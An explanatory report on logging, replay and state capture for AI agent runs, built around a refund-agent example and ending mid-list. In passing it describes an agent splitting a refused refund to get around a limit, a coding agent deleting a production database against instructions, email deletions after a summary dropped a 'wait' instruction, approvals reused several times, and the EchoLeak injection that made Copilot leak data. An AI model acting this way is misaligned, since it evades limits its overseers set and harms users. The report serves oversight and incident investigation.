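# Logging and replay requirements for AI agent runs, and when to refuse an increase in autonomy

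## What an agent run is and what it means to reconstruct one

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. It may search a database, edit files, send messages or move money, and what it does at one step often depends on something it read several steps earlier. Logging means storing what happens as the agent works. Replay means using that record to go through all or part of the work again. Engineers use both to find faults, and investigators use them after an incident. Both also matter in deciding how much autonomy an agent should have, meaning how much it may do without a person's check. In *Observability and Replay*, a chapter of a consultant's self-published manual, Nakrani states a strict rule: "You do not grant autonomy you cannot reconstruct." Whether that rule is sensible depends on what reconstruction involves,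 which in turn depends on what an agent does during a task.

### One run of a refund agent

An imaginary online shop uses an agent to answer its customers. The agent can look up orders and request refunds, but an employee must approve every refund. Its team now wants it to issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits agents, because it calls for judgement about exceptions. In an undated post on Shopify's developer forum, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer asks how to make merchants comfortable with removing manual approval for refunds up to about that amount.

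A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. In this example, the run begins when a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund on order 184. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles the context, which is the exact text and other input that the model will receive at this step. Here it consists of the shop's instructions and refund policy, a description of each available tool, and the customer's message. The model then writes some reasoning (it needs the order details before it can assess the claim) and a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, in this case look up order 184.

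The model cannot access the order database directly. The harness reads the request, checks whether the agent has permission, and runs the lookup. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) divides actions at this point into those the harness allows automatically, those that require approval, and those it prohibits. This shop's harness allows lookups automatically. The database returns one kettle, priced at $48 and delivered nine days ago.

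That result is an observation, meaning anything that enters the context from outside. The harness appends it to the earlier text and sends the whole context back to the model. The model writes that the claim falls within the shop's 30-day policy and requests a refund of $48 on order 184. Refunds require approval, so the harness pauses and shows the request to an employee. She approves it, and the payment service returns a confirmation number, which becomes the next observation. At the third step the model writes a reply to the customer and makes no tool call, which ends the run.

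Commercial agents follow the same pattern on a larger scale. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex alternates between querying the model and executing its tool calls, possibly hundreds of times before the model produces a final message. The context is harder to determine than the kettle example suggests. Once the conversation exceeds a certain length, Codex replaces the input with a shorter list of items that represents the earlier conversation. The model then works from different text than a person would see when scrolling back. OpenAI's server also assembles the final prompt and controls part of its content, so the harness on the user's machine never holds the complete text. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) likewise checks after every tool result whether the context has grown too long, and condenses it if so.

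The team's plan would change one permission rule in this machinery, and the model, its instructions and its tools can stay as they are. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the level of autonomy as a parameter of the harness, which an organisation can adjust for each task and each tool. The plan would also take the employee out of the run. She compared the request with the order before any money moved, and could say afterwards what she had seen. Without her, the shop will have to rely largely on the record, meaning everything it has stored about the run, to understand a bad refund.

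### What a server log leaves out

Suppose the agent, now working alone, refunds $184 for the $48 kettle because it has somehow used the order number as the amount. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) test a replay tool on six incidents, including a failure of this kind, which they repair with a flat cap on refunds. The shop's $200 limit, also a flat cap, would stop the same mistake on order 1842 but allows it here, on order 184.

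An ordinary server log will have a line for this refund with the time, the account that made the request, the order number, the amount and a success code. The software could not detect anything wrong, because an authorised account made a well-formed request below the limit.

Several different events could have produced this log line. The model may have misread a correct order record. The database may have returned the wrong price. The customer may have asked for $184, or planted an instruction in the message. The harness may have cut the lookup result short, leaving the order number as the only figure in the model's context. Each would need a different fix. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the context the model had when it requested the refund.

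In conventional software, a programmer can often trace a log line to its cause by reading the code, because the code determines what follows from a given input. But no line of code in the harness turns a $48 order into a $184 refund. The amount came from a model's response to a particular text, and without that text a programmer has little to examine. Nakrani describes a similar case, in which an agent found the disputed amount blank on an invoice and credited the full $14,000 instead. By his account, finding the bug took three days without a trace of the agent's observations and reasoning, and eleven minutes with one. This is one consultant's anecdote, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't establish how large it usually is.

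Logs designed for agents are better, but uneven. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logs commonly retain inputs, outputs and timing, but fewer record the model's reasoning or the permissions that governed an action. These gaps matter after serious failures. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) observes that in a case like this investigators can establish that the agent acted, but perhaps not who authorised the action, which policy applied or what reasoning led to it. The gaps may partly result from how developers build agents. According to Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, developers typically start with a chat loop, add tools and rules, and attach logging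 later as a by-product of the real computation.

### Four levels of reconstruction

Reconstructing an agent run means establishing from the record what the agent observed, decided and did, well enough to test a proposed cause. People use "reconstruction" for tasks of very different difficulty, and they use "replay" just as loosely. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) distinguishes seven claims that "replay" can cover, ranging from identical files to agreement with the state of the outside world. The coarser scale below is sufficient for judging whether a record is good enough. It is this report's own and not an industry standard.

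| Level | What someone can do | Question it answers | The $184 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcome | Establish the final effects of the run | What changed in the world? | $184 left the shop's account for order 184 |
| Readable trace | Read the contexts, model outputs, tool calls and results in order | What did the model have in front of it, and what did it do next? | The context gave the price as $48; the model wrote 184 as the amount |
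| Playback | Run the harness again, with every model output and tool result served from the record | Does the record account for the whole run, and what did the surrounding software do? | The permission check compares the amount with $200 and never with the order total |
| Restart with a change | Resume from a chosen step with new input, code or instructions | Would the run have gone differently? | With a check against the order total, the refund does not go out |

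Knowing the outcome is enough for some purposes. The shop can correct its accounts and count how often refunds exceed the price of the goods without any logging specific to agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that an auditor who cannot say exactly what a workflow did may still be certain that it stayed within certain bounds. For instance, if all of the agent's refunds pass through one payment account, a complete ledger for that account shows the most money the agent can have given away, though not why, even if the rest of the record is missing.

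A readable trace narrows down the possible causes of an error. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, reports that an examiner can often follow the chain from a user's request through the model's written reasoning to the tool call. In the refund case, a trace with $48 in the context and 184 in the tool call rules out both the database error and the shortened result. It does not show whether the wording of the policy, the layout of the order record or chance produced the slip. According to the OpenClaw study, a model's decisions are not deterministic, so even a complete set of inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation. If a trace ends with a refund request and no reply from the payment service, the steps are readable but the outcome is unknown until someone checks the ledger.

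During playback, if the harness receives the recorded model outputs and then makes a request that is not in the record, either the record is incomplete or the software has changed since the run. An engineer can also stop playback at any step and inspect the ordinary code. But playback cannot show whether a repair would have worked, because every result comes from the original run. When Chawla and Koul served every model output and tool result from the record, their test failed both the faulty tool and the repaired one in all six incidents. When they ran the tool live on the recorded request, the test distinguished the two versions. They simulated the model calls, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how a live model would behave.

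Restarting a run with a change comes closest to an experiment. If the change is to ordinary code, such as a check on the amount, one trial may be enough to show whether it prevents the error. If the change is to text that the model reads, the model has to run live. Because the same context can produce different outputs, the team will then have to compare how often the error occurs with and without the change.

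A run can be safe to restart at one step and unsafe at the next. Nakajima tested his own software on 5,540 public logs, at all 317,296 points where a log could be cut. He could rebuild the recorded state at every point, but continuing was unsound at 36,251 of them because they fell between a request to the model and its answer. At another 120,969, a continuation had to reuse a recorded result instead of making the call again. The refund agent has a similar problem between the refund request and the payment service's confirmation. Someone who restarts the live agent there does not know whether the money has already moved, and may pay the customer twice.

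### Origins

The most familiar precedent for a readable trace is the flight recorder, which stores instrument readings and cockpit sound throughout a flight so that accident investigators do not have to rely on surviving witnesses. Playback comes from software engineering. Chawla and Koul relate their method to record-and-replay debuggers, and cite 2017 work by O'Callahan and colleagues on capturing an entire program execution and reproducing it faithfully. An ordinary program will generally repeat itself if it receives the same inputs at the same points, so a debugger can record those inputs and when they arrived, then recompute the rest. Language models do not reliably produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so replay tools for agents store the model's outputs too.

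Proposals to give outsiders comparable visibility into agents followed in 2024 and 2025. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from an aviation classification that traces an accident from the crew's actions back to working conditions, supervision and the organisation. For agents, they look for causes in the system's design, the circumstances of its use, and errors of observation, understanding, decision or execution, and ask what information would test each hypothesis. Their main recommendation is that developers and deployers store, by default, complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component. They weigh the value of complete logs against storage demands and privacy, citing 2024 work by Chan and colleagues.

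One of their cases shows how little outsiders can learn about a failure without such records. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from them whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request, or had identified the command as malicious and complied anyway.

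## Choosing what to record at each step

Better records might have settled the open question about EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of Microsoft's defences and the later patch. A team can choose which fields to record in the same way before anything goes wrong, by asking which explanations of a failure it couldn't test without each one. The $184 refund for a $48 kettle can serve as an example.

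### Identifiers and configuration

Every run needs an identifier, and everything the harness stores about the run should include it. Without one, an engineer who finds the $184 payment in the ledger may not be able to find the conversation that led to it, particularly if the agent was serving dozens of customers at the time. When one agent starts another, the records of the second run should include its parent's identifier as well as its own. If the refund agent asks a second agent to judge a photograph of the cracked lid and nothing links the two runs, the shop cannot tell whether the second agent misjudged the photograph or received a poor instruction.

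The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) recommends such links in an undated guide to observing agents, which also describes how an identifier can follow a request into other organisations' systems. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The July 2026 version of MCP sets the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, so the shop's harness and the server behind a tool can file their records under the same identifier.

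Each tool call also needs an identifier. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that gives every proposed call a stable identifier, because model providers represent tool calls in different ways. The identifier connects the permission decision, the execution and the result. If the agent looks up two orders at once, the identifier shows which result belongs to which request.

The harness should store the exact model version, because a product name is too vague. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter its users excessively. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. A shop that had logged only "GPT-4o" could not have worked out whether a rise in generous refunds began with the update. The harness should store the version named in the request and the one named in the response, since they can differ.

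Sampling settings control how the model chooses among likely continuations of a text. The best known is temperature, which makes the choice more or less random. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random choices. Reusing a seed makes the same output more likely but does not guarantee it. If the log omits these settings, anyone who reruns the model is testing a somewhat different system.

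The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can change between runs. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. If someone at the shop edited the refund policy on Tuesday, an investigator needs to know which wording the agent had on Wednesday. The log only needs to record a version number, as long as the shop keeps the text of every version unchanged.

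Tool definitions belong in the record for a similar reason. The model reads them and uses them to choose tools and fill in arguments. AAIF traces many wrong tool choices to overlapping descriptions, and Jin and colleagues list hidden instructions in a tool's description among the threats to an agent. If the shop's refund tool described its amount field as "order value", the number 184 might be a result of that wording rather than a random slip, but a reviewer could only consider this if the record included the definition.

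### What the model received and what it wrote

The harness should save the context immediately before sending it to the model, because earlier copies may differ. Agentao, for instance, formats every tool result and then redacts or tidies it before sending it. In a harness like this, the database's log could contain a complete order record even though the model received one without a price.

In another example from Ezell and colleagues, a support agent usually looks up a customer's order history but sometimes hits a request limit and gives generic advice instead. Someone who read only its answers would suspect poor judgement, but the saved context would show that the agent never received the order history.

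The place where a team collects data affects what it can record. Some companies route all model requests through a gateway, a server that relays them to providers. A gateway is a good place to record those requests, but it misses tools and retrieval that run inside the application, as Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry. The harness handles both, so it is the better place to build the main record.

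The log should include the model's output as it was before the harness interpreted it. The harness converts this output into a tool call with named arguments, and the code that does this can have bugs. If the log contains only the finished call, a bug that copied the order number into the amount field would look like a mistake by the model. Recording why the output ended is also useful, because a model that reached its length limit may have stopped halfway through a request.

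The output includes any reasoning text the provider returns. Ezell and colleagues value this text because it may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan, though they warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Some providers return only a summary or nothing, so the record should state whether it holds the full text, a summary, or no reasoning text. Otherwise a later reader may take an empty field to mean the model did not reason.

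### Tool calls and their results

It is easy to shorten the arguments and results of tool calls too much. AAIF's sample record of a search replaces the arguments with a redaction mark and the result with the summary "10 issues returned, 3 open". An engineer can tell that the search ran and took 1,247 milliseconds, but not what the agent searched for or which issues it then read. A similar summary for the kettle, "1 order found", would fit any of the explanations for the refund.

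Timestamps put these events in order and let an investigator compare them with other systems' logs. Without them, the shop could not tell whether the agent read the kettle's price before or after a colleague corrected it. Timestamps work best alongside a sequence number that the harness assigns to each event. Agentao can run independent tools at the same time, so results may reach the log in a different order from the one in which the calls began, and clocks on different machines may disagree by more than the time between the events being compared.

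### Permissions, refusals and approvals

Jin and colleagues set out rules for the events that a harness should log around each tool call. Every attempted call has a permission event, which records whether the policy allowed it, denied it or required a person's confirmation. Every call that runs also has a start event and an end event, and the end event records success or failure. The three must occur in that order:

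permission decision ≺ start ≺ end

where ≺ means "comes before". A call that the policy denies, or that someone cancels, has a permission event and a final event marked as cancelled, so that nobody can mistake it for a successful action. Each event has a kind, a session, a turn, a time and a payload with the details, and the harness only ever adds events to the end of the log.

These rules make missing events visible. A refund with a start event but no end event may or may not have gone through. If a call has a start event but no permission event, either it bypassed the permission check or the log is incomplete.

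The log should record refusals as well as completed actions. Suppose the refund agent requests $510, the harness refuses because of the $200 limit, and the agent then issues three refunds of $170. Without a record of the refusal, the three refunds would look ordinary, and the shop would not know that the agent had worked around the limit when deciding whether to raise it. To discourage such workarounds, Agentao tells the model after each refusal not to attempt the same thing by other means. Checking whether this instruction worked also requires a record of the refusal.

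The permission event should also record which rule decided the outcome and the values that rule checked. Agentao combines fixed safety checks, restrictions on the particular run, the organisation's rules, general permission modes and each tool's defaults, and any of these may decide whether an action is allowed. In one of the paper's examples, a support agent may send a reply to a customer if the call includes a confidence value of at least 0.9, which the model itself supplies. After a bad reply, the team would need both the value and the rule to decide whether the threshold was too low or the model was overconfident.

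Agentao's published pseudocode does not fully follow the paper's own rules. If a call is malformed, the pseudocode sends the model an error message but logs no event. If the policy requires confirmation, it logs the decision to ask a person but not the person's answer. It also logs the start event only after the tool has returned, so a crash before then would leave no record that the call began. A team that adopts the rules should write each event as it happens. Jin and colleagues report no quantitative evaluation, so the case for the rules rests on their reasoning.

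When a person approves an action, the record should identify them and include their answer, the time, the exact arguments they approved and what they saw when deciding. If the employee's screen read "Refund $184 on order 184?" and did not show the order total, she had nothing to compare the amount with. A record of only her approval would make her look careless. Linking the approval to the exact arguments also prevents approval for a $48 refund from later appearing to cover one for $184.

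Under the shop's plan, a standing rule would take the employee's place for refunds of up to $200. The record of each refund should therefore identify the version of the rule in force, and the shop should record who adopted that version and when. Otherwise an investigator could establish that the agent was permitted to make the refund, but not who had decided to permit it.

### What to retain, and for how long

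Ezell and colleagues recommend complete logs of the main model and other components, including filters, the code that interprets outputs, and any second model that checks the first. Each log should include timestamps, anonymised identifiers for the user and the session, location data, and an identifier for the component.

Their list goes beyond the steps of the run. Developers should keep a change log for every new model version, covering its training data, feedback and learning methods, as well as changes to the harness. For tools, developers and deployers should retain:

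- what the agent did or tried to do with the tool, and what information came back;
- the instructions the agent had for using it, and how it received them;
- how the agent gained access, for example with a user's password or an account of its own;
- any personal information that the tool could use to tailor its results;
- the tool's state before, during and after the interaction, such as the contents of a shopping cart;
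- any errors and their causes.

Each item helps test a particular kind of explanation. Change logs and component logs help identify faults in the system's design. User prompts, web pages and tool details help identify problems in the circumstances of a run, such as a planted instruction or a service that was down. The model's reasoning and outputs help with both, and with working out whether the model overlooked or misunderstood something. Exact versions and sampling settings are mainly useful for rerunning the incident. No single organisation will hold all of this. The refund shop, for example, can keep its prompts and tool results, but only the model's developer knows what changed in training.

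Ezell and colleagues say an organisation can publish redacted logs in an incident report while keeping the complete logs available to investigators. They suggest keeping complete logs for a fixed initial period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. They also suggest longer storage, even without a reported incident, for agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases from users' accounts. An agent that pays out refunds is similar to both. Their recommendations come from an analysis of possible causes of incidents and one case study based on public information. They did not test whether investigators with these records reach better conclusions.

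AAIF takes a different view of complete logging. Its guide argues that storing every prompt and output by default creates privacy, retention and security problems, and advises teams to begin with descriptive data and capture full text only for a sample of runs, for failures, or while debugging. For other runs it proposes a "context receipt". This is a short list of what went into the context, including the versions of the prompt and the tool catalogue, the identifiers and versions of retrieved documents, their ranking, and the number of tokens they added. (A token is the unit of text that a model processes, often a short word or part of one.)

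A receipt is enough to explain some failures. If the agent relied on last year's refund policy, the document's version would show it. In the kettle case, the receipt would confirm that the order record reached the context, but not that the price was missing from it or that the customer's message contained a planted instruction. Capturing full text "for failures" is also difficult because failures can go undetected during the run. In AAIF's own account of agent failures, the run finishes, no error appears and the monitoring screen stays green. By the time the shop notices the $184 refund, the text will be gone unless the harness was already saving it.

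For an agent that only reads and summarises, receipts and a sample of full runs may be enough. For one that moves money, it is better to save everything at first and reduce it to receipts once the period for complaints has passed. AAIF also suggests marking each tool call that has an effect outside the agent, so a team could keep the full text of runs that contain one.

### What OpenTelemetry standardises

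A team can take the names for these fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data. Many commercial tools read these formats. The basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start time, end time and named attributes. Spans can be nested, so a run can appear as a tree with model calls and tool calls as its branches.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the attributes for calls to a model and for the tools it uses, and assigns each attribute a requirement level. The "opt-in" level means software should leave the attribute out unless the user asks for it.

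| Information | Requirement level |
|---|---|
| Operation and provider | Required |
| Requested model, conversation identifier | Required when available |
| Seed | Required when the request includes one |
| Model that responded, temperature and similar settings, token counts, reason the output ended | Recommended |
| Tool name and tool call identifier | Recommended |
| System prompt, input messages, output messages | Opt-in |
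| Tool definitions | Opt-in |
| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in |
| Permission decisions and human approvals | No attribute |

With the default settings, the shop would record which model ran, how many tokens it used, which tool it called and how long everything took, but not the text of instructions, messages or outputs. OpenTelemetry leaves this text out because it is sensitive and often large. For busy production systems, it recommends storing the text separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference on the span. The document does not yet define a common method for recording these references.

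According to TinyFish, the environment variable `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` controls whether message content is recorded. Turning it on does not ensure a complete copy, because the conventions allow software to shorten messages. Under the same conventions, the record of a retrieved document should include at least an identifier and a relevance score, but these cannot recover the original text if someone has since edited the document. A team that wants to reconstruct runs should therefore compare a few finished traces with the real contexts.

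The last row of the table is a more serious gap for decisions about autonomy. TinyFish also notes that the conventions have no attribute for a person's approval and no link between an approval and the action it authorised. In *Proposal*, the GitHub user slovingu8688-beep asked the project for a standard event for actions that a system considered but did not carry out. Until something like this exists, teams can add their own attributes alongside the standard ones.

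The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, found in May that they still had "Development" status and no public timetable for a stable version. In June the project moved them to a separate repository. On 21 August 2026, Wang found that they were still in development, that the new repository had no official release, and that capturing content was still opt-in. Attribute names may therefore change during a log's lifetime, so each record should state which version of the conventions it follows, and the team should keep a copy of that version. Agentao similarly saves snapshots of its event format so that replay files remain readable after an update.

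### The cost of storing the text

Storage cost is one of OpenTelemetry's reasons for leaving content out, and it depends heavily on how a team stores the text, because each context repeats most of the one before it. Take a run of 100 steps whose context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 tokens a step. The last context has 208,000 tokens. If the harness saves a full copy at each step, the total is

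100 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 10,900,000 tokens.

An append-only log stores the initial context once and then only what each step adds, including the last:

10,000 + 100 × 2,000 = 210,000 tokens.

The full copies take up about 52 times as much space as the append-only log. At roughly four bytes per token of English text, the copies take 44 megabytes and the log takes 0.8. A company with 10,000 such runs a day would store about 440 gigabytes of full copies daily, or 8 gigabytes of logs. The gap widens with longer runs because the total for full copies grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At 200 steps, the full copies total 41.8 million tokens and the log totals 410,000. The three-step kettle run would need only 36,000 tokens for full copies at the same rates, so an agent with short runs can save every context in full.

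For long runs, the append-only form saves space but requires some extra bookkeeping. For each step, the log must list in order the pieces that made up the context, because a harness may shorten an old result, remove a message, change the available tools or condense the conversation. If the harness only added text to the end, joining the initial context and the additions from the first 39 steps would be enough to rebuild the context at step 40.

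These lists can also grow large. If each step adds a model output and a tool result, complete lists for 100 steps contain about 10,000 references. At 32 bytes each, they would take up about 320 kilobytes, more than a third of the size of the text. Recording only the changes from the previous step, with a complete list every 20 steps or so, avoids most of this storage.

The log must contain each piece of the context in the form the model received. If the harness shortened an order record, the log must include the shortened version, to rebuild the context, and the original, to show what was lost. It must also identify the system prompt, tool definitions and settings at each step, and the version of the harness code that assembled the context. Changing a separator or the order of fields would produce a different context from the same pieces.

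Finally, the harness should store a hash of each complete request it sends. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the value. An engineer who rebuilds a context can confirm that the copy is exact by computing its hash and checking that it matches the stored one. A mismatch means that something is missing or altered, but the engineer can't tell what from the hash alone. Storing an occasional full copy, particularly after the harness has rewritten the context, helps narrow down where the difference began. The harness can also run the comparison itself at each step, while it still has the real context to fall back on. These checks cover only the request the harness sends. When a provider's server adds text of its own, as OpenAI's does for Codex, the team cannot rebuild that part from its own log.

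## Capturing the state around the agent

A log can contain every word the model read and still not show what caused a bad refund. Suppose the trace shows that the order lookup returned a price of $184 for a kettle, and the agent refunded $184. A week later, an investigator opens order 184 and finds a price of $48. Either the lookup tool misreported the price, or the database held a wrong price that an employee has since corrected. Both would produce the same trace. To tell which happened, the investigator needs the database as it was at the time of the lookup.

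Restarting a run with a change requires capturing even more, because a trace covers only what the agent read. If an engineer rewords the refund policy and restarts from the second step, the agent may look up the customer's earlier orders, which the original run never read. The trace doesn't contain those orders, and today's database may return something different from what the agent would have received during the original run.

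*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) took 50 command-line tasks that an agent could complete, interrupted each run once at a random point, and resumed it from different kinds of saved state. With only the conversation restored, replaying the recorded model outputs completed 6% of the tasks. Restoring the files as well raised this to 48%. A live model, which could notice missing pieces and try to repair them, completed 28% with the conversation alone and 34% with the files as well. Many of these tasks relied on programs running in the background, which neither method saved. In a later test on code repair, where background programs rarely matter, restoring the conversation and files was enough for every task. The state a team needs to save therefore depends on the tasks its agent performs.

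### Files and running programs

Coding agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. A snapshot of the files can be fast on file systems that use copy-on-write. The snapshot marks the current version, and the system copies a block of data only when something later changes it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a file snapshot took at most 22 milliseconds. Saving running programs takes longer because the software has to write out their memory. When 64 sandboxes each saved 1 GB of memory at once, the job took 47 seconds.

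The saved files and memory have to come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring only the files leaves a running program with contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, while a program whose memory alone is restored continues with files that have changed since. The simplest safeguard is to pause the sandbox between two tool calls and save both.

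Other measurements cover narrower kinds of state. *RippleCP* archives a coding agent's workspace files and rebuilds the rest from the transcript. *Turn*, a programming language for agents, saves the agent's own memory and its position in its program. Dong and colleagues measured their four figures below on the same task, but the other figures come from different machines and workloads.

| What the system saves | Time to save | Time to restore | Source |
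|---|---|---|---|
| Whole virtual machine (E2B) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Dong and colleagues |
| Whole virtual machine (CubeSandbox) | 840 ms | 644 ms | Dong and colleagues |
| Changes to files and memory (DeltaBox) | 11 ms | 2 ms, or 9 ms from disk | Dong and colleagues |
| Files only, then repeat all earlier actions | not given | 14,200 ms | Dong and colleagues |
| Workspace files and transcript | 4,380 ms | 9,690 ms | *RippleCP* (2026) |
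| Agent's own state, 5,000 memory entries | 7 ms for both together | | *Turn* (2026) |

Most steps need no new snapshot. Across three agents, Wu and colleagues found that 70–87% of steps changed neither files nor running programs. The tool call doesn't reliably show which steps those are. In one set of runs, 60% of calls were shell commands, and a command that runs a script could do almost anything. Crab therefore monitors what the operating system does. It missed no changes in a test on 2,063 hand-labelled steps. When 96 sandboxes shared a machine, saving everything after every step made some runs take 3.78 times as long.

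Storage may be a tighter limit than time. The checkpoints in *RippleCP* averaged about 14 MB after compression. If a quarter of the steps in a 100-step run changed files, and the harness kept a checkpoint of that size after each of those steps, the run would take up about 350 MB, compared with 0.8 MB for its append-only log. At 10,000 runs a day, the checkpoints would take up 3.5 terabytes daily. Saving only what changed reduces this considerably, as does taking snapshots only at the start of the run and before consequential actions.

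Some checkpoint tools save less than an investigator would want, because they are designed for crash recovery. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes checkpointing in Inspect, the institute's framework for testing models. Inspect saves the agent's messages, the event history and files in chosen directories, but not the memory of running programs, tools in progress or effects outside the sandbox. By default, it saves a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens and deletes the checkpoints once an evaluation completes successfully. Users can choose to keep them, and an investigator would need to, because the agent may have done something wrong even in a run that ended without an error.

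### Databases, web pages, clocks and permissions

Many databases offer point-in-time recovery. The database keeps a full backup and a log of every later change, so an engineer can restore the backup as a separate copy and apply the changes up to 10:02 on the day of the refund. This works only while the backup and the change log still exist, and it can be a slow way to recover a single record.

Version numbers are often more convenient. If each edit creates a new version of an order and the database keeps the old ones, the lookup can return the version number along with the price. The trace then shows that the agent read version 3 of order 184, and anyone can check whether version 3 listed the kettle at $184.

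A third method saves what the agent is about to overwrite. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places a relay between the agent and a database. For each change the agent makes, the relay copies the affected rows, applies the change and records which rows are new. These steps run in one transaction, so they all succeed or all fail together. The method doesn't cover edits that an employee makes without going through the relay.

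The harness has to store the responses it receives from external websites, because its operators can't restore those sites to an earlier state. If the agent works from screenshots, the harness should store those too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) notes that a screenshot of a changing interface cannot be fetched again. It estimates that a thousand text audit records take up about half a megabyte, while a thousand full screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes. Cropping saves space but may remove a part of the screen that later matters.

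Clocks are easy to overlook. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, and the kettle arrived nine days before the claim. If an engineer restarts the run four weeks later with a live clock, the harness counts 37 days and the agent refuses the refund. Nakajima avoids this by forbidding agent code from reading the clock directly. The code takes the time from the recorded event instead, and the same rule covers random numbers and new identifiers.

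Permission rules, like the system prompt, need numbered versions that are kept unchanged. The record should include what each credential, such as a password or access key, allowed at the time, but not the secret itself. Memory snapshots may still contain such secrets, so they need tight access controls.

Approvals are an exception to the rule that everything should return to its earlier state. If an employee approves one refund and the harness later restores a snapshot from just before the payment, the approval may look unused. Shah and Kathrotia cite 2026 work by Xu and colleagues in which agents that retried or resumed could use one approval several times. The remedy was to count each use in a separate, permanent store. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related safeguard that records irreversible actions so a restored run can take them into account.

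### Memory that outlasts a run

Some agents keep notes from one run to the next. Suppose the refund agent wrote in March that a customer's claims are always genuine, and in July it refunds him without checking. July's trace will contain the note but not its source. The harness should log each read of a note with the exact text retrieved, and each write with the run that made it and the passages it drew on. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping those source passages for as long as the note exists, which may be much longer than the shop keeps other logs.

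Harnesses also merge old entries in these notes, a process called consolidation. A merged note can sound more authoritative than its source, as when "The customer says he has a lifetime guarantee" becomes "customer has a lifetime guarantee". Shah and Kathrotia cite a 2026 benchmark in which Zhan and colleagues found this kind of lost qualification in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Logging the entries before and after each merge would let a reviewer see where the qualification disappeared.

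### When a summary drops an instruction

Compaction, in which the harness replaces a long context with a summary, can remove the only text that would show an action was wrong. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not permit any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

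The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user's first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction explains many of the deletions, but not all.

In one session, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. A reviewer who started from that summary would find a request to delete spam, a user telling the agent to continue, and an agent that deleted ten emails, so the agent would seem to have followed instructions. The reviewer would have to compare the summary with the original conversation to learn that the user had forbidden the deletions.

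In larger tests, which mostly used instructions the researchers had inserted into long conversations, summaries kept an average of 17% of the instructions. More survived in shorter contexts, with about 90% kept in one set of 10,000-token conversations. Wang and colleagues also extracted the user's constraints separately and attached them to the summary, which preserved over 90%. Such a list would help a reviewer as well as the agent. The harness should log each compaction as a separate event, with the full text before it, the summary, the model and prompt that produced the summary, and the constraints that applied before and after.

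### Recording and testing transfers of state

Rollback, which returns an agent to an earlier point, can also be incomplete. The harness may restore the files but leave notes that the abandoned attempt wrote to long-term memory. Cached data can also remain on the model's server. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, found that cached data from an abandoned attempt changed a later decision in 25 of 63 tests on open models, even though the new request no longer contained the attempt's text. This applies to servers that keep a session's cache through a rollback, and it is unknown whether hosted services do so.

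Shah and Kathrotia treat all these events as transfers of state, in which the harness moves information between the context, the run's history, long-term memory and the environment. They distinguish eight kinds: receiving an observation, assembling the context, compaction, writing to memory, consolidation, taking an action, rollback, and delegating to another agent. Each produces a record of its inputs and outputs, where the content came from, which approvals applied and which checks ran. A rollback record also lists the snapshots of files, history and memory, the server's cache identifier if available, and any outside effects that had already happened.

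To test the design, they built a harness component in Python and ran 240 multi-step sequences, half normal and half with a deliberate fault. There were six families of fault, with 20 runs each:

- an observation with a planted instruction and a forged source;
- a constraint lost in compaction;
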